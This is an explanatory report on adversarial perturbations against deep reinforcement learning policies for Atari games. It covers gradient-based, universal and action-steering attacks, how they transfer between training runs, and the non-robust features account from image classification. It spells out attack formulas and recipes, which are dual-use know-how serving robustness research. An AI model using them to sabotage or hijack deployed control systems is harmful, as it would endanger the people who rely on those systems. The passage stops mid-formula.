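# Shared adversarial directions and non-robust features in deep reinforcement learning policies

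## Background: policies, small input changes and sensitive directions

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to act by trial and error. The network receives an observation, such as a video game screen, and produces an action. It then receives a reward, and training adjusts the network to collect more reward over time. The resulting rule for mapping observations to actions is called a policy. In 2017, several research groups showed that a change to the observation too small for a person to notice can make a good policy play badly. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, a term from image recognition, where neural networks have the same weakness.

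Researchers usually compute a perturbation for one policy and one observation, choosing the change that does the most harm there. Some of these perturbations also do harm on other frames of the same game, to policies trained with a different algorithm and, in some experiments, to policies for a different game. The reason is less clear. One explanation is that policies rely on input patterns that are useful but fragile, and that different games contain similar patterns.

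### From a screen to an action

Most of the experiments use Atari 2600 video games, run through a platform called the Arcade Learning Environment. Researchers model each game as a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. The reward in an Atari game is the change in the score. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish, though many set-ups also impose a time limit, such as the 30 minutes of play described in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019).

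The standard policy for these games is a deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). It rests on the Q-function. For a state s and an action a, Q(s, a) is the total future reward that a player can expect after taking a in s and playing as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The best possible Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

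Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. During training, a program plays the game, stores what happened, and repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap between the two sides.

The raw screen is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The program turns it grey, then shrinks and crops it to 84 by 84. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so the program stacks the last four processed frames to form the observation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the differences between these frames give an approximate velocity. The 2013 network passes the observation through two convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns in the image, and then through a layer of 256 units. It outputs one number for each available action, and games have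 between 4 and 18 actions. A larger version from 2015, which *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) reuses with small changes, has three convolutional layers and 512 units.

The output numbers are estimates of Q, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. When the top two estimates are close, a small change in them can change the action. Suppose that at some moment in Pong, a table-tennis game, the network's estimates are 0.82 for moving up, 0.80 for staying still and 0.41 for moving down, so the paddle moves up. If a change to the observation lowers the first estimate by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.01, the paddle stays still instead and may miss the ball.

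These estimates are in units of the training reward, not the game's score. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training because scores differ so much between games. They then tested the policies on the real scores.

### Observations as points, perturbations as vectors

An observation consists of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. It is therefore a point in a 28,224-dimensional space, and a perturbation is a vector of 28,224 numbers added to it. The vector's direction determines which values go up, which go down and in what proportion, and its size determines how far the observation moves. Doubling every number in the vector doubles its size without changing its direction.

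*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), which also supplies one of the perturbation methods below, defines the family of norms that this literature uses to measure the size of an input change. The l2 norm is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The l-infinity norm is the largest entry and the l1 norm is the sum of the entries, both ignoring signs. For the vector (0.3, −0.4, 0), the l2 norm is 0.5, the l-infinity norm is 0.4 and the l1 norm is 0.7.

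In 28,224 dimensions the norms can disagree wildly. The three perturbations in this table all have the same l2 norm:

| Perturbation | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value changes by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 values change by 0.02 each | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| All 28,224 values change by about 0.0012 each | 33.6 | 0.2 | 0.0012 |

The first is a visible dot. Nobody could see the last one.

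In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave an influential explanation of why an invisible change can matter: many tiny changes add up if they all push the same way. Suppose a Q-value were just a weighted sum of the 28,224 brightness values, with every weight equal to 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each value by 0.001, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, would raise the sum by 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 0.28. If the 28,224 signs were chosen by coin flips instead, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the sum would typically change by about 0.0017. That is smaller by a factor of 168, the square root of 28,224, even though the two perturbations have the same size in every norm and differ only in direction.

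Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Huang, Papernot and colleagues reported a result consistent with this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). Their perturbation made a Pong policy's paddle miss the ball, but it was so small that it disappeared if they rounded the picture to the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file. The attack worked on the unrounded picture.

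### Three ways to compute a perturbation

Gradient methods need a quantity to push up or down. For an image classifier it is the training loss, which compares the network's output with the correct label. Huang and colleagues had no label, so they assumed that the policy's own choice was right. Write a₀ for the action that the policy takes on the clean observation x. Their loss is

J(x′) = −log π(x′, a₀), with π(x′, a) = exp(Q(x′, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(x′, b)/T)

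where the sum runs over all actions b. The function π is a softmax: it turns the Q-values into probabilities, and the temperature T sets how strongly the highest value dominates (Huang and colleagues used T = 1). The detour is necessary because a DQN simply takes the action with the highest value. Almost any tiny change of input leaves that choice as it was, so the choice itself has a gradient of zero and gives no direction to follow. The loss J rises smoothly as a₀ loses ground to the other actions.

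The fast gradient method finds the direction in which J rises fastest at x and takes a single step along it. For a limit ε on the l-infinity norm, the perturbation is

δ = ε · sign(∇J(x))

and for a comparable limit on the l2 norm it is

δ = ε√d · ∇J(x) / ‖∇J(x)‖₂

where d is the number of dimensions, so that √d = 168 for an Atari observation. Huang and colleagues also used an l1 version, which spends the whole budget on the few values with the largest gradients. In Pong it painted a false ball below the real one.

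A Carlini-Wagner perturbation is the smallest change, in l2 norm, after which the policy takes a different action. It comes from a search rather than one step:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max( Q(x′, a₀) − max Q(x′, a), −k ), where the inner maximum runs over all actions a other than a₀

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as another action's Q-value rises relative to that of a₀, and stops falling once it is higher by a margin k. The constant c balances the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that still produces a successful perturbation. Their original attack aimed to make a classifier choose a particular wrong class. The version here uses Q-values in place of the classifier's scores and accepts any action other than a₀.

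The elastic-net perturbation is a small change that also touches few pixels. Chen, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *EAD* (2017) by adding an l1 penalty:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

With β = 0, this is the Carlini-Wagner problem. As the table above shows, one change of 0.2 and a hundred changes of 0.02 have the same l2 norm, but the l1 norm of the hundred changes is ten times as large, so the new term penalizes them more. After each step of the search, the algorithm resets any value that has moved by β or less to its original value.

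### Harm without a correct label

A classifier's mistakes, such as labelling a cat as a dog, are easier to count than a policy's, because a policy that moves left instead of right may lose nothing. In Pong, for example, a brief wrong movement loses no points while the ball is travelling away. The new action might even be better than the original, since the policy was not perfect. The consequences of an action may also appear only thousands of steps later, as Mnih and colleagues pointed out.

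Perturbing an observation does not change the game itself. Schott, Delas and colleagues stress in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) that the perturbation affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision. The sensible measure of harm is therefore the reward at the end of the episode.

Much of the evidence on sharing comes from one researcher, Ezgi Korkmaz of University College London, and this report uses her definition of a sensitive direction. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2022), she defines a direction as sensitive for a policy if adding a small step along it to every observation sharply lowers the expected total reward, while a step of the same length in a random direction leaves the reward about the same. She first considers calling a direction sensitive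 if a small step along it changes the action, but rejects this for the reason given in the previous paragraph. Comparing with a random direction excludes policies that any noise would disrupt. The definition sets no threshold for "sharply", so whether a direction qualifies is partly a matter of judgement.

Korkmaz also gives a simple case in which a single direction must change the policy's action on many frames. Suppose each action has a fixed weight vector, and the policy takes the action whose vector has the largest dot product with the observation. Let b be an action that earns no reward in many of the states where the policy normally earns some. Adding a positive multiple of b's weight vector to any observation raises the value of b. If the weight vectors are not too alike and the gaps between action values are bounded, a large enough multiple makes the policy choose b in every state.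 A random high-dimensional vector is almost at right angles to all the weight vectors, so adding it changes the action values very little. Korkmaz proves this only for linear policies and calls the extension to deep networks plausible.

Her later paper *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a criterion that takes less computation. It treats the gradient of J at a single observation as a sensitive direction, which can be computed without running an episode. When T is small, J is close to the gap between the highest Q-value and the Q-value of a₀, divided by T, so the gradient points in the direction where the policy's choice changes most easily. However, a choice can change easily when it does not matter for the return, and the criterion does not measure that effect.

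To compare games with very different scores, Korkmaz scales the loss of reward to an impact:

impact = (clean score − perturbed score) / (clean score − minimum score)

An impact of 0 means no harm, and an impact of 1 means the policy gets the minimum score. Scores in Pong range from −21 to 21. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Korkmaz reports an average score of −20.8 under Carlini-Wagner perturbations. If the policy scores 21 without perturbations, the impact is (21 + 20.8) / (21 + 21) = 41.8 / 42, or 0.995, which matches the figure in the paper.

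The two papers define the minimum differently. The 2022 paper uses the score that results from taking the worst possible action in every state, while the 2023 paper uses a fixed minimum score for the game. In some games this makes a real difference. For example, if a clean policy scores 1,000 and a perturbed one scores 400, the impact is 0.6 with a fixed minimum of 0. If always taking the worst action yields 200 points, the same drop gives an impact of 600 / 800, or 0.75. Each reported impact is also an average over only ten runs, so impacts are not comparable across the two papers to the second decimal, and in some games not even to the first. In the 2023 paper, the Carlini-Wagner impact for the game TimePilot is 0.567 with a standard error of 0.159.

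### Two questions about sharing

An adversarial direction can be shared in several senses. A direction computed on one frame might harm the same policy on other frames, another policy for the same game, a policy for a different game, or a policy trained with an adversarial training method such as SA-DDQN or RADIAL, which penalises sensitivity to small input changes during learning. A direction that is harmful in one of these cases may not be harmful in the others.

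The other question is what we can infer from the sharing about the input features that policies use. A non-robust feature is a pattern in the input that helps predict the right output but that a very small perturbation can reverse. A robust feature stays informative under any perturbation of the permitted size. The idea comes from image classification, where *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that non-robust features are common in standard datasets. For a policy, the "right output" means an action or a value estimate that leads to high reward. If a faint pattern of grey levels tended to appear whenever moving up leads to high reward, training would strengthen the weights that respond to it, even if a very small perturbation could reverse it.

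Korkmaz interprets shared sensitive directions as a sign that the games themselves contain non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also describes "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights and do not directly use any feature of the data. A direction that harms many separately trained policies is hard to explain by such a blind spot. But it could still result from other things the policies share, such as the same network design and the same stack of small grey frames as input. A fall in score alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

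## 2017 to 2023: perturbations that work on many frames and many policies

### Transfer between training runs

Reinforcement learning policies generate their own training data. Two networks that start from different random weights take different early actions, so they learn from different frames and may end up with different weaknesses. In 2017, Huang and colleagues tested whether a perturbation computed on one policy would harm another that had learned the same game separately. They trained policies on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) using DQN, which trains a network to output Q-values, and A3C and TRPO, which train it to output action probabilities. All the policies used the 2013 network design and took a stack of four frames as input.

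For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five policies and kept up to three that scored within 80% of the maximum. Only one A3C policy for Seaquest met this threshold, so there was no second run to compare it with. In each test, one policy (the target) played ten episodes. At every frame, the researchers used another policy (the source) to compute a fast gradient perturbation and added it to the target's observation.

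Perturbations lowered scores most when they were computed on the target policy itself, less when computed on a policy from another run of the same algorithm, and least when computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even in the last case, scores fell significantly in most games, especially at larger values of ε. Huang and colleagues plotted score against ε but gave no summary figure for how much weaker the perturbations became in transfer, so the order is better established than the size of the gaps. They claimed transfer only between policies for the same game. Korkmaz tested transfer between games in 2022.

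Some geometry helps to explain why a transferred perturbation can be much weaker than a direct one and still far stronger than noise. Suppose we take a small step of length ε along the source's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

ε · ‖∇J‖ · cos θ

where ∇J is the target's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If cos θ is 0.3, the transferred step has 30% of the effect of a direct one. For a random direction in 28,224 dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/168, or 0.006. A modest overlap between two policies therefore makes a transferred step about 50 times as effective as a random one, and a larger ε can make up for much of the remaining loss.

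The l1 perturbations were nearly an exception to the ordering. For most games and algorithms, they did almost as much harm when they came from a different algorithm as when they came from the target. But at ε = 0.001 the l1 budget is about 28 (0.001 × 28,224), enough to turn 28 values from black to white. A false ball drawn this way in Pong would mislead any policy that tracks the ball, however robust its features, so l1 transfer is weaker evidence of shared non-robust features than l-infinity transfer is.

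Later work also found that perturbations transfer between policies only partially, and that transfer depends heavily on the source. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested related agents on a simulated reaching task. Their average shortfall from the maximum score was about 0.76 with perturbations from one source agent and 0.55 with those from another. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy* (2025) found similarly uneven transfer between imitation-learning algorithms for robots. The training method may also matter. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), perturbations computed on image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning transferred much less well than those computed on conventionally trained ones.

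### Reusing a perturbation on later frames

Huang and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every frame and did not compare the results with random noise. Kos and Song (2017) made that comparison in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* and also tried using the same perturbation for several frames. Their A3C policy for Pong took a single 42 by 42 pixel frame as input. Random noise between 0 and 0.02 per pixel did little harm, while noise between 0 and 0.05 severely reduced the score. Fast gradient perturbations succeeded with a change of only 0.001 per pixel.

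At that size, Kos and Song tried two schedules. In one, they perturbed only every tenth frame, which was not very effective. In the other, they computed a perturbation on every tenth frame and kept adding it to the frames in between. This did as much harm as computing a new perturbation for every frame, so the old perturbation must still have been working on frames it was not made for. However, ten consecutive frames of Pong are nearly identical, since only the ball and the paddles move.

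The timing of perturbations also mattered. Kos and Song perturbed a frame only when the policy's estimate of future reward was above a threshold, which happened about 120 times per episode. This did much more harm than perturbing every tenth frame, which took about 125 perturbations. A perturbation that affects many frames therefore does not necessarily lower the score much.

*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) proposed computing one perturbation from the first k frames of an episode and adding it to every later frame. A second version uses only the 20% of those first k frames in which the Q-values differ most between actions, on the reasoning that a wrong action does more harm there.

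### Computing a universal perturbation

A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that works on most inputs. The idea comes from image recognition, where *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one small pattern, added to most natural photographs, changes the label that a classifier gives them. For a policy, the simplest recipe has four steps:

1. Let the policy play one episode and store its observations.
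2. Choose k of them and compute the gradient of a loss such as J at each.
3. Average the k gradients.
4. Keep only the sign of each entry of the average, and multiply by ε.

The perturbation is δ = ε · sign( (1/k) Σ ∇J(xᵢ) ). Averaging preserves what the gradients have in common and cancels much of the rest. If 100 gradients of equal length were at right angles to one another, their average would have a cosine of only 0.1 with each of them and no systematic overlap with the gradient of a new frame. The perturbation can therefore do consistent harm on new frames only if the gradients share a component.

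Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, used this recipe and a slower search adapted from the image work. Both start from a copy of the policy's weights and one stored episode. The search first discards observations in which the choice of action matters little, judged by how much the Q-values vary between actions after a softmax. It then sets the perturbation δ to zero and goes through the remaining observations one at a time. If adding δ already changes the action, it moves on. If not, it finds the smallest extra change that does so, adds that to δ, and cuts any entry larger than ε back to ε. It repeats this pass until δ changes the action on 95% of the stored observations or it reaches a limit on the number of passes.

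The program treats the Q-values as locally linear to find the smallest extra change. If two actions have estimated values of 0.82 and 0.80, and the gradient of the difference between them has length 0.5, the shortest step that makes the values equal has length 0.02 / 0.5, or 0.04. Spread evenly over 28,224 brightness values, this step changes each one by about 0.00024. Since the network is not exactly linear, the program recomputes the gradient and repeats the step until the action changes.

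Tekgul and Marchal tested the perturbations on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. For each game they trained a DQN policy and two policies with algorithms that learn action probabilities, A2C and PPO. They averaged scores over ten episodes and used different random seeds from those in training. Random noise caused no significant drop. The search, when it could use a different pattern for each of the four stacked frames, cut the score by more than half in every case once ε reached 0.004. At ε = 0.01 Tekgul and Marchal report a complete loss of performance from every method, except against the PPO policy for Freeway. Their scores for the DQN policies show that "complete" is slightly generous in one game:

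| Perturbation, ε = 0.01 | Pong score | Freeway score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 |
| New fast gradient perturbation for each observation | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| Universal, from averaged gradients | −21.0 | 0.5 |
| Universal, from the search, four different frame patterns | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| Universal, from the search, same pattern on all four frames | −19.8 | 4.0 |

The last row is the most demanding test because it uses the same 84 by 84 pattern on every frame. The attack therefore cannot rely on differences between the frames in the stack, which carry the information about motion, but it still removes 88% of the Freeway score.

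Adversarial training has protected policies only partly against these perturbations. Kos and Song had found that retraining their policy on perturbed frames made it resistant to fast gradient perturbations, including sizes not used in the retraining. Tekgul and Marchal note that by 2021 other researchers had found such retraining unstable and weak against stronger attacks. They tested a newer kind of adversarial training, the state-adversarial method behind SA-DDQN. In Pong, the policy kept its perfect score of 21 at ε = 0.01, but at 0.02 the universal perturbations reduced it to −20.6 or lower. A Freeway policy trained the same way held up better, scoring 30.0 without a perturbation, at least 29.4 at 0.02, and 21.1 at 0.05.

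### One mask for each action

The perturbations described so far only push a policy away from its preferred action. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020), in *CopyCAT*, computed fixed patterns, called masks, that push it towards a chosen action, with one mask for each action in the game. To make the mask for action a, they collected 10,000 observations and adjusted the mask on small batches of them to raise the average log-probability that the policy takes a. A penalty kept the l2 norm down, and no entry could exceed ε. During play, they added the mask for the desired action only to the newest frame, because the older frames in the stack had already received their own masks.

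Hussenot and colleagues tested whether their masks could make a DQN policy imitate one trained with Rainbow, an improved successor to DQN. They used Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, three games where Rainbow scored clearly higher. At each step they added the mask for the action the Rainbow policy would take. Across five DQN training runs, with separate masks for each, the masks controlled more than 99% of the actions, and the DQN policies reached Rainbow's scores. This needed an ε of about 0.04 or more, four times the bound at which Tekgul and Marchal destroyed performance. Steering a policy is harder than disrupting it, and at each step Hussenot and colleagues could choose the mask for only the newest of the four frames.

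Hussenot and colleagues also computed a new targeted fast gradient perturbation at every step, again only on the newest frame. In Space Invaders, these perturbations produced the intended action at most about 75% of the time and never raised the agent's score to Rainbow's. The fixed masks came from a long optimization and each fast gradient perturbation from a single step, so this result does not show that fixed patterns are inherently stronger.

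The result resembles Korkmaz's linear example, in which adding enough of one action's weight vector makes the policy choose that action in every state. Hussenot and colleagues similarly hypothesize that a mask moves all the observations together into a region of input space where the policy takes the target action.

### What works across states, and why

If a universal perturbation sharply lowers the score and noise of the same size does not, the perturbation is a sensitive direction in Korkmaz's sense. Many of the states that one policy visits share this direction, including states in episodes not used to compute it. Tekgul and Marchal copied the weights of the policy they attacked, and the main CopyCAT experiments also had access to the weights, so these results don't test whether policies from different training runs share such directions.

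Work on image classifiers suggests a geometric reason why one perturbation can work on many inputs. Near each image is a boundary where the classifier's answer changes. *Universal adversarial perturbations* reported that the directions of the shortest paths across this boundary are correlated between images and lie largely in a low-dimensional subspace. A single vector from that subspace can push many images across their boundaries, and a small sample of images is enough to find one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, proved that small universal perturbations exist if the boundary curves consistently along directions that many inputs share, and they found such curvature in deep networks.

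Some of the sharing across states in Atari may simply come from how similar the frames are. The background hardly changes, and one episode looks much like another. Tekgul and Marchal applied the averaged-gradient recipe to a classifier of varied photographs to check how much it benefits from this similarity. The recipe changed the label of at most 30% of the photographs, compared with 78% for the search method at the same bound.

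In another CopyCAT experiment, Hussenot and colleagues replaced the trained DQN with one whose weights were still random. Masks could steer this network too. It was easier to control than the trained one, and the fast gradient perturbations now worked at least as well as the masks. A network with random weights has not learned which patterns predict reward, so its sensitivity must come from the network design, the random weights and the range of inputs. A universal perturbation is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a policy relies on non-robust features of the game. A perturbation that works on several separately trained policies is more informative, because their random starting weights differ.

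CopyCAT offers only a preliminary result on whether masks transfer between policies. Hussenot and colleagues trained masks on four DQN policies for Air Raid and used them to attack a fifth. They generated 100 candidate masks per action and picked the best by querying the attacked policy, so the test did not measure transfer alone. The masks worked, though less well than masks made with access to the policy's weights. Hussenot and colleagues expected targeted masks to transfer poorly in general, because different runs of the same reinforcement learning algorithm can produce very different decision boundaries.

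### Masks chosen not to transfer

Tekgul and Asokan (2023), in *FLARE*, used this variation between runs as a way to identify stolen policies. A mask works as a fingerprint if it makes the original policy and its copies take the same wrong actions but does not have that effect on independently trained policies.

To find such masks, they changed the loss in the averaged-gradient recipe. Write L(π) for the loss J of policy π on a masked observation. The new loss is

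L(original) − average of L(independent)

where the average runs over five independently trained policies. An independent policy counts only in states where it and the original take the same action on the clean observation. A mask that raises this loss disrupts the original while disturbing the others as little as possible. Tekgul and Asokan then kept only the masks that passed two thresholds. One was for the share of states in which the mask changes the original's action. The other was for that share multiplied by (1 − agreement), where agreement is the fraction of masked observations on which an independent policy takes the same action as the original. As printed, their formula uses the independent policy that agrees least, so one very different policy among the five is enough for a high score.

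They tested the method on Pong and MsPacman with A2C, DQN and PPO, which gave six original policies and 30 independent ones, five for each original. For each original they generated up to ten masks with an l-infinity bound of 0.05. They added each mask to a suspect policy's observations for 40 steps and compared its actions with the original's on the same masked observations. Agreement of at least 0.5 counted as a vote for "stolen", and they classified the policy by majority vote across the masks.

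Exact copies agreed with the originals almost completely. For independent policies, average agreement was below 0.5 for every game and algorithm, and the vote never flagged one as a copy, although one or two masks occasionally reached 0.5. The masks also still worked on moderately modified copies. After 200 more episodes of training, agreement in Pong was still 0.94 for A2C, 0.90 for DQN and 0.88 for PPO. In MsPacman it was 0.62 for A2C but only 0.16 for DQN and 0.25 for PPO. The extra training had badly damaged those two policies, with impacts of 0.87 and 0.51.

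So at least some sensitive directions are specific to one training run. But Tekgul and Asokan searched for such directions, which can be easy to find even when policies have a lot in common. Suppose, as before, that the gradients of two policies have a cosine of 0.3. If we remove the part of the first gradient that lies along the second, a small step along what remains has almost no effect on the second policy. Its effect on the first is still √(1 − 0.3²), or 95%, of that of an equal step along the full gradient. With five other policies, whose gradients all have a cosine of 0.3 with the first and with each other, the figure is 89%. Huang and colleagues' partial transfer is therefore compatible with FLARE's private masks.

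A mask may still harm the other policy when agreement is low, because that policy may make a different mistake. In Pong, the two policies may even make the same mistake through different actions. Kos and Song point out that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects (up, down and nothing), and the agreement formula counts two different actions as a disagreement even if both move the paddle up.

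A more informative test for the question of sharing is one that Tekgul and Asokan ran to see whether a dishonest accuser could fool the system. They computed masks for one policy without the term for independent policies and without the second threshold, so nothing selected against transfer. They then measured agreement with other policies trained by the same algorithm. One of these was chosen because it behaved most like the accuser's policy on clean frames. The results for Pong at a bound of 0.05 were:

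| Algorithm | Agreement with the most similar policy | Average agreement with the others |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| DQN | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| PPO | 0.56 | 0.56 |

In MsPacman, no figure at this bound was above 0.26. So even without selection, most universal masks did not make separately trained policies take the same actions, though PPO in Pong was a partial exception.

When Tekgul and Asokan raised the bound to 0.5, half of the full brightness range, agreement with the most similar policy was 0.40 for both A2C and DQN, with a standard deviation of 0.49 and four votes out of ten. Four masks producing complete agreement and six producing none would give the same figures. One plausible explanation is that a strong mask makes each policy repeat a single action, which may or may not be the same across policies. Average agreement with the other DQN policies was only 0.05, although a mask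 of that size should ruin almost any policy's play, so a mask can harm several policies without making them take the same wrong action.

How a perturbation is computed also affects how well it transfers to other policies. Tekgul and Asokan compared their masks, which use the full bound of 0.05, with masks from a search for minimal changes. After a DQN policy for Pong was trained for 200 more episodes, agreement was 0.92 with the full-size masks and 0.12 with the minimal ones, in states where the policy's clean action had not changed. A minimal perturbation moves the observation just past a decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary can undo its effect. Carlini-Wagner perturbations are also minimal in this sense unless the margin k is large. If one fails on another policy, the two policies may still share the adversarial direction and differ only in how far the observation must move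 along it before the action changes.

Only adversarial training defeated the fingerprints without making the copied policy play worse. When Tekgul and Asokan continued training a copied DQN policy for Pong with RADIAL, agreement fell to 0.04 and the policy still played perfectly. They then computed new masks for an original policy that already had RADIAL training, and agreement stayed at 0.84 to 0.89 after further RADIAL training of a copy. The adversarially trained policy still had universal sensitive directions at a bound of 0.05, but the masks made for the standard policy no longer pointed along them.

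## 2019: the claim that adversarial examples come from useful but fragile features

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples come at least partly from the data, because a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, including non-robust features that people cannot see. Researchers had known for years that adversarial perturbations transfer between separately trained image classifiers, and most had treated this weakness as a defect of the networks.

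### Useful and robustly useful features

The formal definitions cover a problem with two classes. Images x and their labels y, each +1 or −1, come from a distribution D. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over D is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over D. In other words, f tends to be positive when the label is +1 and negative when it is −1. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

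E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

where the infimum (inf) picks the most harmful perturbation δ from a permitted set Δ(x), such as all perturbations with an l2 norm of at most ε. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above 0 but fails the second even for γ = 0. The worst permitted perturbations make its average correlation with the label negative.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, has 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. Suppose each value is 0.002 above average in class +1 and 0.002 below average in class −1, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single value is almost useless for predicting the class, but the scaled sum of all the values has a usefulness of 0.74. Moving every value by 0.004 against the label, about one grey level, changes this to −0.74. Now suppose that one patch has a brightness of 0.7 in one class and 0.3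 in the other. Its brightness has a usefulness of 1, and the same perturbation lowers this only to 0.98. Standard training does not discourage use of the sum, because it rewards correlation with the label and ignores robustness.

### Training on filtered images

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a classifier adversarially and assumed that the activations in its last hidden layer mainly represent robust features. For each training image x, they started with a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted it over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as x. They gave the result x's label, then trained a new classifier on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard classifier in place of the adversarially trained one.

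| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at l2 norm 0.25 | Accuracy at l2 norm 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images filtered by the adversarially trained classifier | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images filtered by the standard classifier | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the vulnerability cannot come from the network design and training algorithm alone.

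The gain does not hold up well under other attacks. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, a classifier trained on filtered images had only 2.0% accuracy at an l-infinity bound of 8/255, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. The paper suggests that this is because the new classifier found fragile patterns again in images that were supposed to contain only robust ones. Using it as a filter in turn produced images that looked like those from a standard classifier.

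### Training on the wrong labels

The filtering result shows that something in the original images leads to fragile classifiers. It does not show that the perturbations themselves carry information about the correct class. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a second experiment:

1. Train a standard classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image, say of a cat, and compute a perturbation with an l2 norm of at most 0.5 that makes the classifier answer "deer".
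3. Store the perturbed image with the label "deer". A person still sees a cat, so the label looks wrong.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new classifier on the result, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3% of clean CIFAR-10 test images right when each wrong class was picked at random, and 43.7% when a fixed rule shifted every class to the next one (cats always become deer). Guessing would give 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

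This experiment is decisive because, under the fixed rule, only the perturbations connect the label "deer" with real deer. If the perturbations only exploited quirks in the first classifier's weights, the second classifier would learn to detect those quirks, which would not help it recognise a clean photograph of a deer. Every cat in the training set is labelled "deer", so a classifier that learned from the visible content would call clean cats deer and get almost nothing right.

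Ilyas and colleagues found that the new classifier gave the correct class for 43.7% of clean images and the shifted class for 16.2%. When they computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained classifier instead, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Those perturbations carried little usable information, so the new classifier learned from the images' visible content.

The version with random labels is weaker evidence. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features could account for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team's reply, explains how. With random labels, a robust feature starts out uncorrelated with the label, and a perturbation can add a faint correlation in the right direction. Under the fixed rule, the same feature starts out strongly correlated with the wrong label, and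 a small perturbation cannot reverse that.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the experiment is a special case of learning from a model's errors. A network can learn to classify clean images from a completely mislabelled training set even if nobody perturbs the training images. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the new classifier copies features from the old one, but replied that this could produce good accuracy on new images only if those features were useful.

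### How the account explains transfer

Two networks trained on separate samples from the same distribution are likely to learn the same useful patterns, including the fragile ones. A perturbation that reverses a fragile pattern will then cause errors in both.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five network designs. They trained each on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50 classifier and measured its accuracy on clean images. They also trained each design normally and measured how often the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled it. The designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often. The trend fits the account, but it rests on five designs. A design that closely resembles a ResNet-50 might both learn more from the relabelled images and be fooled more often for some other reason.

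### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations do not fit the account. He trained ten extra networks from different random weights and looked for perturbations that minimise

L(f, x′, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

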